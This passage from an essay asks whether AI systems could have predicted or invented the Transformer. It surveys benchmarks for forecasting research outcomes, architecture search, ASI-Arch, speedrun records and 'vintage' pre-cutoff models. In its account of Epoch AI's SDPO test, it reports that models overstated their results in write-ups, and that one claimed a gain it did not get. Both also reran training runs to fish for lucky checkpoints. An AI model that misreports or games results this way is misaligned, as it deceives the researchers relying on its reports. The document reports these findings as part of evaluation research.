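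He adds a conditional forecast that would be easier to check. As long as larger language models keep improving, he expects laboratories not to risk a new paradigm. If progress stalls, he expects them to try existing proposals until one works. The hybrids partly contradict the first prediction. Moonshot and Alibaba replaced three quarters of their full-attention layers while scaling was still improving models, because long texts had come to require too much computation. But they made the change gradually and kept enough of the Transformer that people still argue about whether the new models count as Transformers.

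## Can AI systems predict or find better architectures?

Altman said that AI models had become good enough to help search for a new architecture. They could predict which proposed designs will work, so that researchers need to train fewer of them, or they could produce designs themselves. A system could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. For example, someone who could correctly rank every published idea in May 2017 would still have needed somebody to propose stacking layers of self-attention.

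### Choosing between two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for this kind of prediction. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, left the results out of the descriptions, and asked which method had performed better on most of the paper's tests. Their system combined a program that looks up related papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

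The system chose correctly 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe the lower score as no better than guessing, which slightly understates GPT-4.1's performance. They showed the model each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong unless it chose the same idea both times, so tossing a coin for each answer would score only 25%.

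They also recruited 25 language researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority vote in each group was right on 22 pairs in total (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, would have raised the human total only to 27. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so its lead over the researchers is suggestive at best. But the researchers' result gives little reason to think that specialists could have picked out the Transformer in advance.

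The cleanest test, by Wen and colleagues, used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, none of which was an architecture. A language model wrote about half of the ideas, and researchers wrote the rest. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted which of the two would perform better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

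The main benchmark includes pairs in which one idea focused more on new model architectures than the other. The system was right 81% of the time when the more architecture-focused idea had won and 74% when it had lost, so it slightly favoured new architectures but didn't pick them by default.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that much smaller models can learn the task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. It scored 77.1% on the rest. GPT-5, which had no special training, scored 61.1%. They used the same strict scoring, so chance was again about 25%.

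That test covered the same years as the training data, so the model could have done well by learning which ingredients tended to win in that period. On results from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. The field and the date changed together, so the test can't show which caused the drop. The change of date matters more for forecasting. A model trained on the leaderboards of 2014 to 2016 would have learned, correctly, that LSTMs with attention usually won, and might therefore have underrated the Transformer in 2017.

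### Predicting the size of a gain

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show whether it is slightly better or a breakthrough. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to predict results as numbers. Language models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight small machine learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. For half of the changes, they were told to propose something plausible that would make the score worse. Bansal and colleagues tested each change once, and 269 gave usable results.

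To compare tasks, they measured predicted and actual changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. They fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. In the table, R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and the slope is the average increase in the predicted change for each 1σ of actual change. The last column, R² divided by the slope, is the average increase in the actual change for each 1σ of predicted change.

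| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope | Actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The best model's predictions therefore accounted for about half of the variation, and they were usually correct about whether a change would help. Some of its errors were large. GPT-6 Astra had proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in the dog breed program as a change that would lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the change improved the score by 1σ.

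Every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because a forecaster who can't tell which promising ideas will be exceptional does best to predict a moderate gain for all of them. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope of predicted against actual changes would equal R². Opus 5.5's slope is higher than that, so its predictions are a little too extreme. When it predicted a gain of 1σ, the actual gain averaged about 0.8σ.

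Underestimating large gains matters little when choosing the next experiment, because shrinking all the predictions proportionally doesn't change their order. Bansal and colleagues calculate, under simple statistical assumptions, that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first would deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain.

The bias matters more for breakthroughs, because the decision to replace an architecture depends on how much better the new one is. A laboratory that gave up LSTMs in 2017 had to write new software and find a new training method, which few would have done for a small improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found that most later changes to the Transformer saved far less computation than the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer had. A forecaster who had mostly seen small changes might have ranked the Transformer first and still expected only a modest gain.

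These experiments took minutes each, and most of the changes were minor adjustments, so they show how well models predict the results of routine changes. Nobody knows whether R² would be higher or lower for new architectures.

### Learning from past experiments

People who have run many experiments tend to judge the next one better. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They define a "research world model" as a model that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it. They gathered 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to speeding up finished ones. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours on H100s, a fast type of GPU.

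They scored predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the results matches the real one exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 when the prompt included records from the same setting. Records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in five settings where the task was to train a small language model.

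In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models. The weakest model with records scored 0.64, slightly better than the strongest model without them, which scored 0.62. Longer reasoning raised Opus 5's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89.

Records from other settings can mislead a forecaster who doesn't understand the current one. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a training method that had usually helped in the other settings. A simple statistical method that looks up similar past changes therefore predicted that the variant would reduce prediction error by 0.018. But the program being changed already used Muon, and the variant increased the error by 0.036. Opus 5, which could read the program's description, had predicted an increase of 0.035 without seeing any records.

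In early 2017 the closest thing to such records was a comparison of translation systems by Britz and colleagues, all of which were recurrent. Their results would have helped a model rank further changes to recurrent networks. But the result most relevant to removing recurrence was that a decoder without gates failed, which would have lowered the model's estimate of how well the Transformer would work.

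### Searching a fixed menu

Researchers were already using AI to design architectures when the Transformer appeared. In April 2017, two months before the Transformer paper, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google presented a method called neural architecture search at a conference. One network, the controller, generates a description of a second network as a series of choices. A program builds and trains the second network, then uses its test score to reward the controller, making it more likely to repeat choices that led to good scores.

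Zoph and Le used the method to design image classifiers and to look for a better recurrent cell. Every candidate cell computed the new hidden state from the current word x_t, the previous state h_(t-1) and a memory like the LSTM's. The controller selected the operations that combined them, for example whether to add or multiply two quantities and whether to apply tanh to the result. There were about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, of which the search tried roughly 15,000. The best reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, 3.6 better than the previous record.

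None of the cells in Zoph and Le's search could have been a Transformer, because every cell received the earlier words only through a fixed-size state. With more computing power, the search would have found a better recurrent network. Zoph and Le had automated the search but limited it to recurrent cells beforehand, as most language researchers would have done at the time.

In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Le included self-attention among the components a search could use. Their evolutionary search made random changes to the best designs so far and kept the variants that scored well. It started from the Transformer, and searches that started from random designs did considerably worse. The result, the Evolved Transformer, was a refinement of that human design. It matched the original big model's translation quality with 37.6% fewer parameters, but in the later tests by Tay and colleagues it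 outperformed the ordinary Transformer only at the smallest size.

### Systems that write their own code

A language model that proposes changes in words and code is not limited to a fixed set of options, so it could in principle propose any architecture. *NeoResearch* (2026) describes several such systems, including NADER, which takes ideas for changing a network from published papers, trains the modified networks, and records what succeeded and failed.

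The best-known example is ASI-Arch, which researchers mostly based in Shanghai presented in July 2025 in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, partly with moves that experts had not expected. In ASI-Arch, language models proposed designs, wrote and corrected the code, trained the networks and analysed the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that its creators considered better than the previous best of their kind. They also reported that the number of such designs grew in proportion to computing time, and called this relationship a scaling law for discovery.

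Critics objected that the title greatly overstated the results. The gains were small, and the largest models had only about 340 million parameters. The count of 106 is also a weak measure of discovery, because variations on one idea can inflate it. All the designs were forms of linear attention and descended from a human-designed network based on the delta rule. Zhao and colleagues later found that the ranking of such modest improvements can change in larger models. ASI-Arch did show that language models can run the whole cycle of architecture research without constant help, but it didn't produce anything comparable to the step from the LSTM to the Transformer.

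A stricter test is to ask AI systems to make an advance that people have already made but that the systems haven't seen. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was SDPO, a recent method for further training a language model, in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent something that improved on a strong existing method.

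GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported a gain in its write-up. Both models made their results look better than they were in their write-ups, and both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, a practice that Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

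Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments with poor results. A system that proposed the Transformer in 2017 might have abandoned it in the same way, because the usual training method for LSTMs seemed to fail on it.

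Epoch AI's test covers a single training method and no architectures. Public competitions to train small networks as fast as possible provide broader evidence. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the records on seven optimisation problems, including two such competitions, nanoGPT for language and CIFAR-10 for images. AI systems have contributed to both, but neither shows a clear acceleration.

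Most of the AI contributions have been small. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mainly by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75. Fable went further, and its changes included one to pooling, the part of the network that merges neighbouring values. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts Muon, a training method that people invented, among the deeper contributions on nanoGPT. Muon cut training time by 21%. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the nanoGPT task and found that the winning improvements were also to the training method.

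One reason agents haven't taken larger steps may be that they keep returning to what they have already tried. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that research agents stop improving as their history builds up, whether they work alone or in teams. When a team discarded its whole history and restarted from its best design so far, it began to improve again, and its final results were up to 39% better than a single agent's. So the records that help a model judge proposals may also narrow the range of proposals it makes.

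### A language model from before the Transformer

The most direct test of whether AI could have found the Transformer would be to train a language model only on text from before June 2017, give it some GPUs and ask it for a better translation network than the LSTM. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, calls models with such early cutoffs "vintage" and, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes using them to test methods of forecasting and scientific invention.

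Researchers could ask a vintage model for a thousand designs and train the most promising ones. This would be affordable, since training the base Transformer would now take a few hours on one GPU. If stacked self-attention appeared in one proposal out of five, its parts were easy to put together, but not if it appeared in only one out of a thousand. The model could also rank its proposals before researchers trained them, which would separately test whether it could predict how well they would work. Researchers would have to score the designs by their results rather than by their resemblance to the Transformer, because a judge who knows about the Transformer may see it in a vague proposal, and a different design might have worked as well.

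Nobody appears to have published this test, but some of what it needs already exists. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, trained a separate model for every year from 2013 to 2025 on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages available by the end of that year. The 2016 model's training data ends at about the right time. But these models have 149 million parameters and turn documents into vectors for searching and classification, so they can't write a design. A cutoff at the end of 2016 would also exclude the convolutional translation system with attention and the work that separated keys from values, both of which the Transformer's inventors could have read.

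Vintage models that can write have much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog that the group wants to know whether such models can come up with inventions made after their cutoff. The group cites Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent attempt at this.

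Another approach is to suppress specific knowledge in a modern model. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes training a model to forget a well-known algorithm, then testing whether it can rediscover it with different amounts of help. Applied to the Transformer, this would be cheaper than building a vintage model, but the results would be much harder to trust. Almost every paper on language models since 2018 assumes the Transformer, so a model trained to forget the design would still retain information about thousands of its consequences.

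### How knowledge of the answer could leak in

Vintage models have a milder form of the same problem. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text from after the cutoff can reveal an outcome without stating it, because later events influenced what people wrote. For example, a page from 2019 that calls LSTMs old-fashioned reveals part of the answer even if it never mentions attention.

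Text from after the cutoff is hard to keep out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that later knowledge remained in a model despite extensive filtering, and traces some of it to the descriptive data attached to documents. Gebhart and Funk point out that even the tokeniser, which splits text into words and pieces of words, can carry later information. A tokeniser built from later text may have a single token for a term that was rare at the cutoff, so they trained a new one for every year. But they date papers by year of publication and take the text from a 2026 copy of the database, so a paper from 2016 could include passages that its authors added later.

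A test on architectures would have further leaks. A vintage model needs extra training to follow instructions, and if a modern model writes the examples, they may contain modern knowledge. Standard software for neural networks now includes ready-made Transformer layers, which a model could find while writing code. The question can also leak information. Asking for a network without recurrence gives away the hardest part of the answer, and even asking for a successor to the LSTM implies that the LSTM needed replacing.

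Checking the model's explanations would catch only some of this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes finding the earliest date at which people knew, or could have derived, each statement in a forecast. Any statement with a date after the cutoff is a leak. If a vintage model wrote that self-attention had beaten convolutions on English–German translation, this rule would flag the statement. But an invention is something people could have derived from earlier knowledge, so a model that remembered the Transformer and presented it as a chain of reasoning from Bahdanau's attention would pass the check.

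Leakage therefore makes success hard to interpret, while failure could mean that the model was too weak. To check for leakage, researchers could ask the model about other events from after its cutoff and see whether it proposes later improvements, such as rotary position embeddings, suspiciously early. To check whether the model is too weak, they could test whether it can reproduce advances from just before its cutoff when the papers describing them are missing from its training data.

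Asking models about future architectures avoids leakage altogether. Researchers could have today's models propose and rank successors to the Transformer, seal the answers as Gracia did with his research topics, and compare them with whatever the field adopts. They would have to wait for a successor, which could take years.
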